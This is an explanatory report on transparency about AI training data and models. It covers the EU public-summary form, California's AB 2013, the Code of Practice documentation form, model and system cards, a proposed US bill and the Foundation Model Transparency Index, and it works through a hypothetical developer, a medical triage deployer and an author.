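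Machine-readable formats let software process a dataset's documentation. Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a dataset's files, fields and licence in a form that search engines and training tools can load directly. SPDX and CycloneDX grew out of software bills of materials (lists of every component in a program) and now have versions for AI. Jewitt and colleagues point out that these formats depend on someone having reliable licence information to enter, which their audit found missing.

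Gebru and colleagues didn't want anyone to automate datasheets, because answering the questions is meant to make people think about their work. Mahari and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody can write hundreds of datasheets by hand, so their tool automatically generates a summary of sources and licences. Both seem right about different parts of the job, since software should record the 150 billion visits and people should write the reasons.

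*AI Training DataBrief*, a paper among the Virginia General Assembly's legislative studies, found no accepted or leading standard for training data transparency. In 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, began a project to write early drafts for standards bodies, and its first topics included dataset and model documentation. The joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC took on a standard for dataset quality and governance. The standard supports the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, so it is more relevant to B's triage assistant than to A's model.

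### Recording the reasons

Orr objects that dataset documentation hides from readers the fact that people made choices. He argues that people build datasets by trial and error, then write documentation that presents the process as a clean, linear story.

This is only partly fair as a criticism of the datasheet method. Gebru and colleagues told dataset creators to read the questions before collecting any data and to answer them stage by stage. Creators who write the documentation at the end are not following the instructions, though this is probably very common.

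The objection holds even if A follows the instructions perfectly. The datasheet has questions about why the dataset exists and why a sample isn't representative, but the developer only has to describe how the data was cleaned, without giving reasons. "We removed low-quality pages with an automatic classifier" would be a true and complete answer, but it wouldn't help someone investigating why the triage assistant underrates chest pain in women.

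Suppose A had also kept a log of decisions. An entry might read: "On 3 March we set the quality threshold at 0.6. At 0.5 we would have kept 2 trillion more tokens, but a small test model trained on them did worse on general knowledge. We did not test medical questions. The filter gives higher scores to text that resembles an encyclopedia, and it removed most patient forums." An investigator who read this would know within minutes where to look, because women describe their symptoms in their own words on patient forums. The entry is useful because it records the rejected threshold and the test that nobody ran, both of which an account written a year later would probably leave out.

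Such logs are practical at least on a small scale. The organisers of World Wide Dishes, a project that collected data on food from many cultures, wrote notes as they worked from November 2023 to April 2024. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025) recounts that nine of them added structured reflections four months after collection ended. These reflections could be checked against the earlier notes, a record that most retrospective datasheets lack.

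A company with thousands of filter settings would have to choose which decisions to log. It could log any that add or remove more than 1 percent of the tokens, but medical text might make up less than that, so the company would need a list of sensitive subjects too. Engineers can also write down a respectable reason for a decision instead of the real one. Storing the log in a system that timestamps every change would stop them from quietly rewriting entries later, but the original entries could still be evasive.

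The biggest obstacle is probably fear of lawsuits, which also discourages full public summaries. An entry recording that the team knew a source was pirated would greatly help anyone suing A, so the companies with the most questionable sources have the strongest reason not to keep a log.

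## Publishing a summary of training data

Company A can keep its logs private, but the EU and California both require it to publish a summary of the data it trained on. The EU prescribes a form for the summary, and California lists the topics it must cover. Neither requires A to name individual works, so an author could read both summaries and still not know whether A had used her book.

### The EU form

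The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that every developer of a general-purpose model must fill in, even if the model is open-source. The developer must publish the completed form by the day the model reaches the EU market, both on its website and wherever it distributes the model. If it later trains the model on data that changes the summary, it must publish an update every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The form covers data from every stage of training, but not documents that the model looks up while answering a question, unless the model also learns from them.

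In the first part, the developer identifies itself and the model, then ticks a size range for each type of content. The ranges for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Company A, with 15 trillion tokens, would tick the last box, as would a company with ten times as many. This doesn't help the author, but it helps company B, which may need to know A's training compute. Ten trillion tokens and 70 billion parameters imply at least 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A third of that is enough to fine-tune the model on about 3.3 trillion tokens, so B can be confident that fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens doesn't make it the provider of a new model.

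The first part also has fields for the languages in the data, the kinds of content and the latest month of collection. A provider has to describe demographic characteristics only if they are relevant and the information is readily available.

The second part is about sources. The required detail varies, because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets:

- **Public datasets.** A must name and link to each "large" one, meaning one that makes up more than 3 percent of all the public-dataset content of its type. It can describe the others in general terms.
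- **Data licensed from copyright owners.** A states only whether it has such licences and for what types of content.
- **Other private datasets.** A names the main ones if they are already publicly known and otherwise describes them generally.
- **Scraped web pages.** A gives its crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the collection period, the kinds of websites and a list of the most-scraped domains.
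- **User data.** A states whether it trained on what people typed into its model or did on its other services, and describes those services.
- **Synthetic data.** A names any model on the market that generated training data for it, and describes any other model it used for this.
- **Everything else**, such as scanned books and data from paid labellers, needs a short description.

The 3 percent rule allows large datasets to go unnamed. If 5 trillion of A's tokens came from public datasets, A would have to name only those with more than 150 billion tokens. A could train on a public dataset the size of Books3, the pirated collection of 196,640 books, without naming it, since at 130,000 tokens per book it would come to about 26 billion tokens.

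In the third part, A describes how it complied with copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the right, so A must explain which opt-out signals it recognised. It does not have to describe filters it used to make the model more capable. A could therefore leave out the filter that removed patient forums and may have caused the triage assistant's trouble with chest pain in women.

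### Naming the most-scraped domains

A domain is the main part of a web address, such as "example.com". A developer must list the top 10 percent of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized firms must list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

A firm that scraped two million domains would have to list 10 percent of them, or 200,000. A small firm that scraped the same number would have to list only 1,000, because that cap is lower than 5 percent of the total (100,000). The 5 percent figure matters only to small firms that scraped fewer than 20,000 domains. The looser rule for small firms mainly lets them reveal less. It saves them little work, since software can print 200,000 names as easily as 1,000.

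Even the full list would leave out 1.8 million domains. A's 15 trillion tokens average 7.5 million per domain. An author's website with a few sample chapters might have 50,000 tokens, so it would probably be too small to appear. The European Commission recommends that developers answer owners' questions about unlisted domains, but this is voluntary.

The ranking method is also unclear. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported uncertainty over whether the 10 percent applies to each type of content or to all types together, and over how to measure size. An hour of video can take up as much storage as a thousand books, so a single ranking by gigabytes would place video sites above publishers. The form requires a list that is "representative" across content types but gives no formula.

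A bigger gap is that the rule covers only pages that A scraped itself or had someone else scrape. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, publishes free copies of billions of web pages, which count as a public dataset. If A took all two million domains from Common Crawl, it could name and link to that dataset instead of listing 200,000 domains. That would be a good answer if A also stated which release it used, since anyone can look up a website in each release's index.

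### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013 requires developers to post documentation on their websites, including a "high-level summary" of their training datasets, before they make a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. The law doesn't provide a form for this documentation. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the law also doesn't define "high-level". According to Shen and colleagues, the bill originally required "a description", but legislative committees softened this to a "high-level summary" after industry groups objected to its vagueness and its weak protection for trade secrets. Later changes let developers give the amount of data in general ranges.

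According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), the law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in US airspace, and defence systems available only to a federal body.

Company B should expect to publish a summary of its medical conversations, because patients use the triage assistant on hospital C's website and the law's definition of a developer includes a company that substantially modifies a system, for example by fine-tuning it. If only the hospital's doctors used the assistant, B would not have to publish one, because a hospital's medical staff do not count as members of the public. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law-firm alert, advises companies that materially modify other companies' models to check whether the law covers them.

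OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. The table compares the summary with the twelve topics.

| Topic in AB 2013 | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, users and trainers, and synthetic data; no names |
| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help its systems understand language and the world |
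| 3. Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" |
| 4. Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| 5. Copyright, trademark, patent or public domain | Some data "may be protected by copyright" and some is in the public domain |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | No direct answer, beyond the mention of partners |
| 7. Personal information | Some data may include it |
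| 8. Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it |
| 9. Cleaning or other processing, and its purpose | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy; steps to reduce personal information |
| 10. Period of collection | From about 2018, and continuing |
| 11. Date of first use | 2021 |
| 12. Synthetic data | Yes |

OpenAI addresses nearly every topic, but almost any large developer could have posted the same answers. It writes that its data "may be protected by copyright", and Google makes a similar admission in a short statement that covers everything from Search to YouTube. This wording is safe because nobody is likely to punish a company for admitting too much. Shen and colleagues describe a similar effect in food labelling, where a US rule on sesame led companies to list it as an ingredient more often.

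Other companies have done more than OpenAI. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) has a numbered heading for each topic. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's document more detailed than OpenAI's or Google's, but still not specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. According to Goodwin, many developers seemed to be waiting for the large companies to publish first and would probably base their own disclosures on those. If they do, their disclosures may be as brief as OpenAI's.

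### Enforcing AB 2013

California's Unfair Competition Law sets a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how a court counted violations. Private claimants can't collect these penalties. Even if they show that the missing disclosure cost them money, they can win only an order to comply or the return of what they lost. The author's best realistic outcome would be an order requiring A to publish a better high-level summary, which still wouldn't name her book.

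Checking compliance would also be slow, because every company can use its own layout. California's privacy disclosures had no standard format either, and critics called them "functionally useless". Food labels have a standard format and expert agencies oversee them, but Shen and colleagues report that 48 percent of the products in random samples from 1994 were mislabeled for vitamin A and C content. California has no comparable agency for AI, and xAI is still fighting the law in court.

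| | EU form | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Mandatory form | Any layout that covers the twelve topics |
| Amount of data | One of three ranges per type of content | General ranges allowed |
| Named datasets | Public ones above 3 percent; main private ones if publicly known | "Sources or owners", with no rule on detail |
| Scraped websites | Top 10 percent of domains; fewer for small firms | No list |
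| Copyright | How the developer complied with opt-outs | Whether the data include protected works |
| Personal data | Whether the developer trained on its users' data | Whether the data include personal information |
| Cleaning | Removal of illegal content | Any cleaning, and its purpose |
| Individual works | Not required | Not required |
| Updates | Every six months, or sooner for significant changes | Before each release or substantial modification |
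| Enforcement | AI Office; up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover | Unfair Competition Law; up to $2,500 per violation |

The EU form is better for most purposes, mainly because of the domain list and the larger fines. California's law is stronger on data cleaning because A would have to give the purpose of every filter, including the one that removed patient forums. But a company can answer that requirement in half a sentence, as OpenAI did.

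### How companies have filled in the EU form

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the EU summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues, who developed the method, broke the form into 242 questions. For each question, an evaluator gives the summary no mark, half a mark or a full mark. Important questions count for more, with weights from 1 to 25 in the lab's *Methodology*. A second person then checks the scores.

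Each summary gets one grade for transparency and one for usefulness. Transparency means the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness means people can find, open and understand the document well enough to act on it. A score of 95 percent or more earns an A+, 50 percent a C and less than 25 percent an F.

The grades have limits. The Lab deducts marks for blank optional fields, so a company could meet every legal requirement and still lose marks. The Lab also assumes that answers are accurate unless something in the summary contradicts them, so an A+ does not show that a summary is true. Companies with simple data also have an advantage. Bria AI scored 95 percent for usefulness, but it trained its image model only on licensed data, about which the form requires very little.

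In January 2026 the team found only five summaries, one of them a Microsoft document that may not have been intended as one. None came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, although the duty had applied to new models since August 2025. Blankvoort and colleagues report that Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv they were working to understand the requirements, and that Mistral did not respond. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, written in December 2025, suggested that companies were buying time before enforcement began, each waiting for another to publish the first full summary. In March 2026 the leading developers had still published nothing that the Lab could assess, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*.

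OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office could impose fines. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports 39 summaries as of 7 August, and the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports 80 by early December. Part of this growth reflects new models. But the leading developers published nothing for months while the duty carried no fines, then published within weeks of the date when fines became possible, which is fairly good evidence that the fines mattered.

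The Lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary and don't have one, up from 20 in August. Google made 14 of them. Some of these missing summaries may not be breaches, because one summary can cover several versions of a model. OpenAI, for instance, published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lab accepts that Sol might not need its own summary if OpenAI built it from Luna, but outsiders can't tell whether that is the case.

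Of the 64 summaries graded by December, seven received an A+ for usefulness. They came from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Bria AI. Pleias, a small French company, had the only summary graded A+ for both qualities. Twenty-seven summaries received a D+ or worse for usefulness.

| Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | B+ to A | A+ |
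| Google | C+ | C |
| Mistral | C | C |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | D to C+ | F to C |

The Swiss result is the most awkward for the large companies because it shows that a good summary is possible for a fairly large model. The initiative's Apertus family includes a model with 70 billion parameters, the same size as company A's. It is less clear that the large companies could publish an equally good summary without legal risk, since they use more kinds of data and face more lawsuits.

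The Lab's most frequent complaint is that developers don't list the domains they crawled. The form requires a list, but as of August the Lab had found no developer that named the websites. Most developers named Common Crawl but not which release they used. Some, including Mistral, left out their crawlers' names, which website owners need to block a particular crawler. Others wrote that they "may" use a certain filter, so readers could not tell whether they had.

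The summaries were also hard to find. The Lab's staff came across Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's almost by accident, and found OpenAI's through a general help page about the AI Act rather than the model's documentation. An author who doesn't know these documents exist is unlikely to find one.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has several of these faults. It names Common Crawl without specifying the release, and it gives categories such as "legal and government resources" in the field for domain names. When asked about licences from copyright owners, OpenAI added a box marked "Other" instead of ticking "yes" or "no". The summary still discloses much more than OpenAI's disclosure in California. It names the company's crawler, GPTBot, and three of the models that generated synthetic data, and it says OpenAI used a US government list of piracy markets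 to help filter out websites. A detailed form seems to get more information out of the same company, even when the company avoids the hardest questions.

The two OpenAI documents are also hard to reconcile. In California the company dates the start of its data collection to about 2018, but its EU summary gives a crawling period that starts in March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed. Perhaps someone else crawled the older pages. The AI Office could ask OpenAI to explain. It has already sent developers its first requests for information, some about copyright, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

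### How much detail each aim needs

Better answers on the same form would help with some aims but not others. Shen and colleagues worked out the least disclosure needed for each aim. Their levels, from least to most disclosure, are a description of the data and how the developer got it, membership access (a yes-or-no lookup for a single document), access to a sample, and access to all the data.

| Aim | Least detail needed | Required by the EU form or AB 2013? |
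|---|---|---|
| Learn whether the data include personal information | Description | Yes in California, partly in the EU |
| Check that the developer had licences | Description of how it got the data | Only in outline |
| Learn what data workers earned | Description of the workers and their pay | No |
| Find out whether one book or one person's records are in the data | Yes-or-no lookup | No |
| Find out whether a medical exam question is in the data | Yes-or-no lookup | No |
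| Measure how well the data represent older patients | Large random sample, or all the data | No |

The author's case shows why a description isn't enough for her. Her book could have reached company A in several ways:

- A's crawler found a copy on a pirate site. If the site is among the 200,000 listed domains, she knows that A took something from it, but not whether A fetched her book or kept it after filtering.
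- The book was in a public dataset. If the dataset is below the 3 percent threshold, A need not name it. If A does name it, she may be able to search it herself, which is the closest the form comes to an answer. But A may have used only part of the dataset.
- Her publisher licensed it. A reports that it has licences for text, and doesn't name the publisher.
- A data broker supplied it. A describes the collection in general terms unless its use is already public knowledge.
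- A bought a printed copy and scanned it, which it can describe as "digitised books".

The European Commission chose this level of detail deliberately. It interprets the AI Act's requirement for a "summary" to mean that developers don't have to list individual works, and the AI Office won't check whether a developer used a particular work.

Testing a model can't settle whether it was trained on a particular book, because it may never reproduce the book even if it was. Shen and colleagues also cite experiments in which models completed passages that were not in the training data, word for word, by piecing them together from fragments.

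### Proposals for work-by-work disclosure

Several legislators have proposed requiring developers to tell copyright owners which of their works were used in training. California's AB 412 would let owners sue a developer that failed to give them a list of their works or notify them as the bill required. As introduced in February 2025, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) set damages at $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, whichever was greater, plus legal costs. A developer that ignored 10,000 owners could therefore owe at least $10 million. Legislators had amended the bill four times by 21 April 2025, but it had not become law by the end of that year. In December 2025 OpenAI's copyright counsel, Mark Gray, urged California lawmakers not to require such disclosure and pointed to the company's growing cooperation with copyright holders, according to Bloomberg Government's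 *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). That cooperation mostly benefits owners large enough to negotiate a contract, such as the Associated Press.

The TRAIN Act, which US Senator Peter Welch introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would let copyright owners get a court subpoena for a developer's training records if they believed in good faith that the developer had used their work. If the developer refused to comply, a court could presume that it had copied the work.

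In the UK, the House of Lords voted repeatedly in 2025 to make AI companies disclose the copyrighted works they used. The House of Commons rejected this each time, and the Data (Use and Access) Act became law that June with only a duty on ministers to report on the subject. In the European Parliament, a report led by Axel Voss called for an itemised list of protected works. The report isn't binding, and only the European Commission can formally propose legislation to carry it out.

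A common objection is that the information for such lists often doesn't exist. Copyright arises as soon as someone creates a work, without registration, so nearly all of the 15 billion web pages that A kept contain protected text. A could publish the addresses of these pages but couldn't identify their owners, who include anonymous forum users and people who have died. *The Data Provenance Initiative* traced datasets from well-known collections by hand and still found no licence for about 30 percent of them.

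This objection is convincing against a complete list of works and owners, but much weaker against a lookup. The author already knows she owns the book and can supply the text, so A only needs to search for it. At about 4 bytes per token, A's corpus takes up 60 terabytes, and even a search index five times that size would cost about $6,000 a month to store, at the two cents per gigabyte assumed earlier. Staff and fast computers would cost more than storage, but probably little compared with training the model. A could ask for proof of ownership to stop rivals from mapping its data with thousands of searches.

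Developers probably worry more about lawsuits than storage, since every "yes" from a lookup could become evidence. The risk of lawsuits is a poor reason for legislators to reject a lookup, because the Commission says the summary is meant to help owners enforce their rights. A lookup would be less valuable where courts treat the training itself as fair use, though an author might still want to know whether the developer had used a pirated copy.

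The harder problem is deciding what counts as a match. If A searched only for exact sentences, it would miss a translation, a paraphrase or a badly scanned copy, and could truthfully tell the author that it had found nothing. If it accepted loose matches, it might report her book as present because a few reviews had quoted it. A law requiring a lookup would therefore have to set a standard for the search and require A to say whether it had found the whole book or only a few passages.

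## Documenting a model for regulators, customers and the public

Company A's training-data summary contains little information about the model. EU law also requires A to document the model, in one version for regulators and another for businesses that build on it, but A doesn't have to publish either. The public gets its information mainly from model cards, and most developers decide for themselves what to include in them.

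### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for developers of general-purpose models. They must have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, keep technical documentation ready in case the AI Office or a national authority requests it, and supply information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems.

The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* page lists what the regulators' version of the documentation must contain. The developer must give basic facts such as the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters and licence. It must also describe the main design choices and the reasons for them, the data, the training compute and the model's energy consumption. For a model in the systemic-risk tier, the developer must add its evaluation methods and results, any adversarial testing (deliberate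 attempts to make the model misbehave), and a description of how the software components fit together.

A's 70-billion-parameter model is below that tier, but A must still include its test results in the technical documentation. Article 53 requires this of every developer, although Annex XI specifies the detail only for the higher tier.

The documentation that a model provider gives to companies building on its model is shorter than the version for regulators. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires it to cover the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the software these companies need, the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type, origin and cleaning of the data. The provider can leave out its training compute, energy use and design reasons. But Article 53 of the AI Act also requires the information to give these companies a good understanding of what the model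 can and can't do, and to enable them to comply with the Act.

### The Model Documentation Form

A company can organise this documentation with a form in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing the code is voluntary. The Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying.

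A signatory must finish the documentation by the time its model reaches the EU market, keep it up to date, and retain old versions until ten years after the model's release there. The form marks who may see each item:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Exact | Range | Range (50 to 100 billion for A's model) |
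| Types of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How A cleaned the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of tokens | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Subjects, regions and languages in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steps against bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for the main training choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
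| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test results | No field | No field | No field |

The form gives a recommended length for most of the written answers. If A kept to these lengths, it would write about 3,000 words in total, and B would see about 1,100 of them.

A should give B its items without waiting for a request. The AI Office gets its items only after sending a request that states the legal basis and purpose, and it may request only what it strictly needs for the task. A national authority investigating the triage assistant would have to go through the AI Office. This protects A's secrets, but it also means that someone has to suspect a problem before the AI Office reads the documentation and can notice, for example, that A took no steps against bias in its medical data.

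The code encourages companies to consider publishing some of the documentation. In *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?*, the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, objects that they don't have to, and proposes public reporting. That would help the author and the patient somewhat, but the form would still have no field for test results, which is its biggest gap.

### What company B needs from company A

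B will have to document its own product if the triage assistant counts as a high-risk system, though those rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires a description of the system's intended purpose, its versions, and how it interacts with other software, including other AI systems. B needs information from A to complete this description, and more information than that to make the assistant safe.

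B should first check whether A permits medical use. The form covers this well, with fields for the acceptable use policy and for the kinds of system that customers should not build the model into. It also gives the maximum input size, so B can see whether the model can take in a long medical history.

The form is much less useful for judging how well the model handles chest pain, so B would have to request test results broken down by sex and age. Under the code, A must normally supply additional information within 14 days if B needs it to understand the model's abilities and limits or to comply with the Act. A can still protect trade secrets. It may also never have run such a test, and the code apparently doesn't oblige it to run one for B.

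So B has to do its own testing. It could write a few hundred pairs of messages that are identical except for the patient's sex and compare the advice. That would show whether the word "woman" alone changes the advice, but it would miss errors that arise because women describe different symptoms. B needs real cases with known diagnoses, perhaps from hospital C, to find those errors.

B should also find out whether A's training data included the medical exam questions that the model scored so well on. B will probably have trouble getting an answer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of 13 major developers adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests.

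Updates are another risk. If A changes the model behind the same online service, B's tests no longer describe the product that patients use. The form lists a model's versions but has no field for how much warning A will give before changing or retiring one. Six of the 13 developers, including Amazon and Meta, didn't disclose a protocol for this. B's best protection is a contract that lets it stay on an old version while it tests the new one.

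B won't see A's training compute, but A's public training-data summary is enough to show that B's fine-tuning is far below the one-third limit for becoming a provider.

### From model cards to system cards

The idea of a standard public document about a model goes back to 2019, when Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card. It would have sections on intended use, training data, test results, ethical considerations and caveats. They wanted the results broken down by characteristics such as age and sex, which is what B needs for the triage assistant.

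This approach suited models that did one thing, such as detecting smiles in photographs. For a general-purpose model, nobody can list every use, let alone test each one on every group. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes a separate format for test results and argues that the original guidance centres on traditional machine learning and fits general-purpose models poorly.

Developers of the largest models have since moved towards system cards, which are longer and concentrate on safety tests. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023. A system card can cover the whole product, including the instructions and filters the company has added around the model. This helps people who use that product, but it can mislead B. If A tests its chatbot with a filter that blocks dangerous medical advice, and B gets the model without the filter, A's good results may not hold for the triage assistant. *EvalCards* makes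 a similar criticism of FactSheets, a 2019 format that describes a whole AI service and makes it hard to tell which results belong to the underlying model.

A newer system card can be less informative than an older one. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI's card for GPT-4 described how the company enforced its usage rules through automated detection, human reviewers, warnings and bans, while the card for o3, a later model, gave much less detail on enforcement. Developers also sometimes publish documentation late or not at all. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

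A common standard could help with the content of documentation, but not its timing. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) outlines guidance and templates for public documentation. NIST considered including AI systems but proposed limiting the standard to datasets and models, which would leave out much of what a system card covers.

### How completely developers fill in model cards

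Most large studies of model cards use Hugging Face. The early ones are dated, but they show how the practice began. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found that cards from companies and on GitHub were more complete than those on Hugging Face, and that even completed sections were often vague. One card described a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" without specifying whether it was trained on news, reviews or social media. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) counted 55,280 models on Hugging Face and found no card for 60 percent of them. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 cards and found that the most downloaded models had longer cards.

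Newer results depend heavily on what counts as complete. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), which checked about 500 models by hand, found that around 81 percent lacked full model details and 91 percent lacked complete information on uses. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found better coverage of some topics, with over 90 percent of its 100 cards covering architecture, test metrics and computing requirements, but it examined only models that had a card and gave credit for partial answers. Several of the topics that matter most for safety appeared in fewer than half of the cards.

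The most recent study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), examined how completely software can fill in a model's component list from its Hugging Face page. The fields that draw on the model card had the largest gaps. Datasets were named for 65 percent of models that linked to a research paper, compared with 35 percent of the rest. Researchers who write a paper have probably already had to record their data, so record-keeping may explain the difference more than the paper itself.

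All these studies check whether a card contains certain information, but rarely whether that information is true. *Model Hubs and Beyond* also found that good documentation did not reliably indicate good performance. Most models on Hugging Face come from individuals or small teams, so the figures are a poor guide to the few large companies from which B would probably buy.

### What the federal bill would require

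H.R. 8094 would turn the model card into a legal document in the United States. The U.S. Congress text gives the FTC a year after enactment to write the rules, which would take effect 90 days later. They would have to cover:

- the sources, size and composition of the training data, how the developer collected it, and whether the developer keeps data from users
- data governance procedures
- intended purposes, foreseen limits and risks, past changes, the version and release date, the data's cutoff date, and the handling of incidents
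- supported languages
- efforts to follow NIST's risk management framework, a similar standard or a published specification of the model's intended behaviour
- performance on standard tests, with the precautions taken in twelve sensitive areas, the first of which is medical questions
- the computing power used to train and run the model.

The FTC would decide which of these items developers must publish and which they need only submit to the agency. It could accept a model card or system card that contained everything required. It would also host the public information in machine-readable form on a central website, which would make the documents easy to find. The EU's training-data summaries have been much less useful than they could be because they are hard to find.

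For company B, the test results would be the biggest improvement over the EU form. But the bill doesn't require results by sex or age, so company A could report one good average on medical questions and hide the problem with chest pain.

The bill allows redactions only for security, public safety or compliance with federal law, and the developer must briefly justify each redaction. It has no exemption for trade secrets. A company could try to present a trade secret as a security matter, but in Europe it can protect its trade secrets openly.

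Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced the first version in 2023. According to Wan and colleagues, it drew on the first Foundation Model Transparency Index. It had much lower size thresholds and directed the FTC to consider what information copyright owners would need to enforce their rights. The 2026 bill drops the reference to copyright owners and requires only a "sufficiently detailed summary" of data sources, so it would be less useful to the author. Beyer's new co-sponsors are Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican. The bill was still in committee when last listed, and both houses are very unlikely to pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when it would lapse.

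### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and Berkeley produce the best-known measure of what developers publish, an index of 100 indicators worth one point each. In the 2025 edition, 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing and labour. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and 36 "downstream" indicators cover its use, including the developer's policies and monitoring.

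For example, a developer gets one point for disclosing how much computing the final training run used, one for disclosing its five largest sources of licensed data, and one for publishing a log of changes to the model.

The team contacted 23 companies in 2025. Seven wrote reports on their main models, and the team compiled reports for six other companies from public sources. Two people scored each report separately, agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 scores and discussed the rest. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

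| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Author of 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | Not scored | 26 | Index team |
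| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | Not scored | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | Index team |

In places, Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the scores in the table fit their overall average of 40.69.

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15 percent of the points. They earned 25 percent for data on how people use their models, 26 percent for computing and 29 percent for the models' impact. Ten of the 13 disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact. Twelve published tests of their models' abilities, which help to sell the models. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and such results can help people sue the company.

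Demand from business customers may partly explain why some companies score higher. The top three all sell mainly to businesses, which have reason to ask for information because they take on some of the risk of any model they build into a product. Releasing a model's parameters is a weaker sign of transparency. The five companies that did so averaged 50 points, against 35 for the others, but three of them, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged only 30.

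### Why the average fell

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025 (rounded down from 40.69). These scores are not directly comparable because the method changed each time. In 2024 the team began inviting companies to write their own reports, which contained new information on about 17 indicators per company. In 2025 it replaced 55 of the indicators, altered 36 and kept nine, partly to stop awarding points for uninformative statements, such as that a language model can generate text.

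The mix of companies changed too. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their average score fell from 55 to 49. The four newcomers averaged less than 22. So most of the 17-point drop came from scoring different companies, and harder indicators could explain much of the rest.

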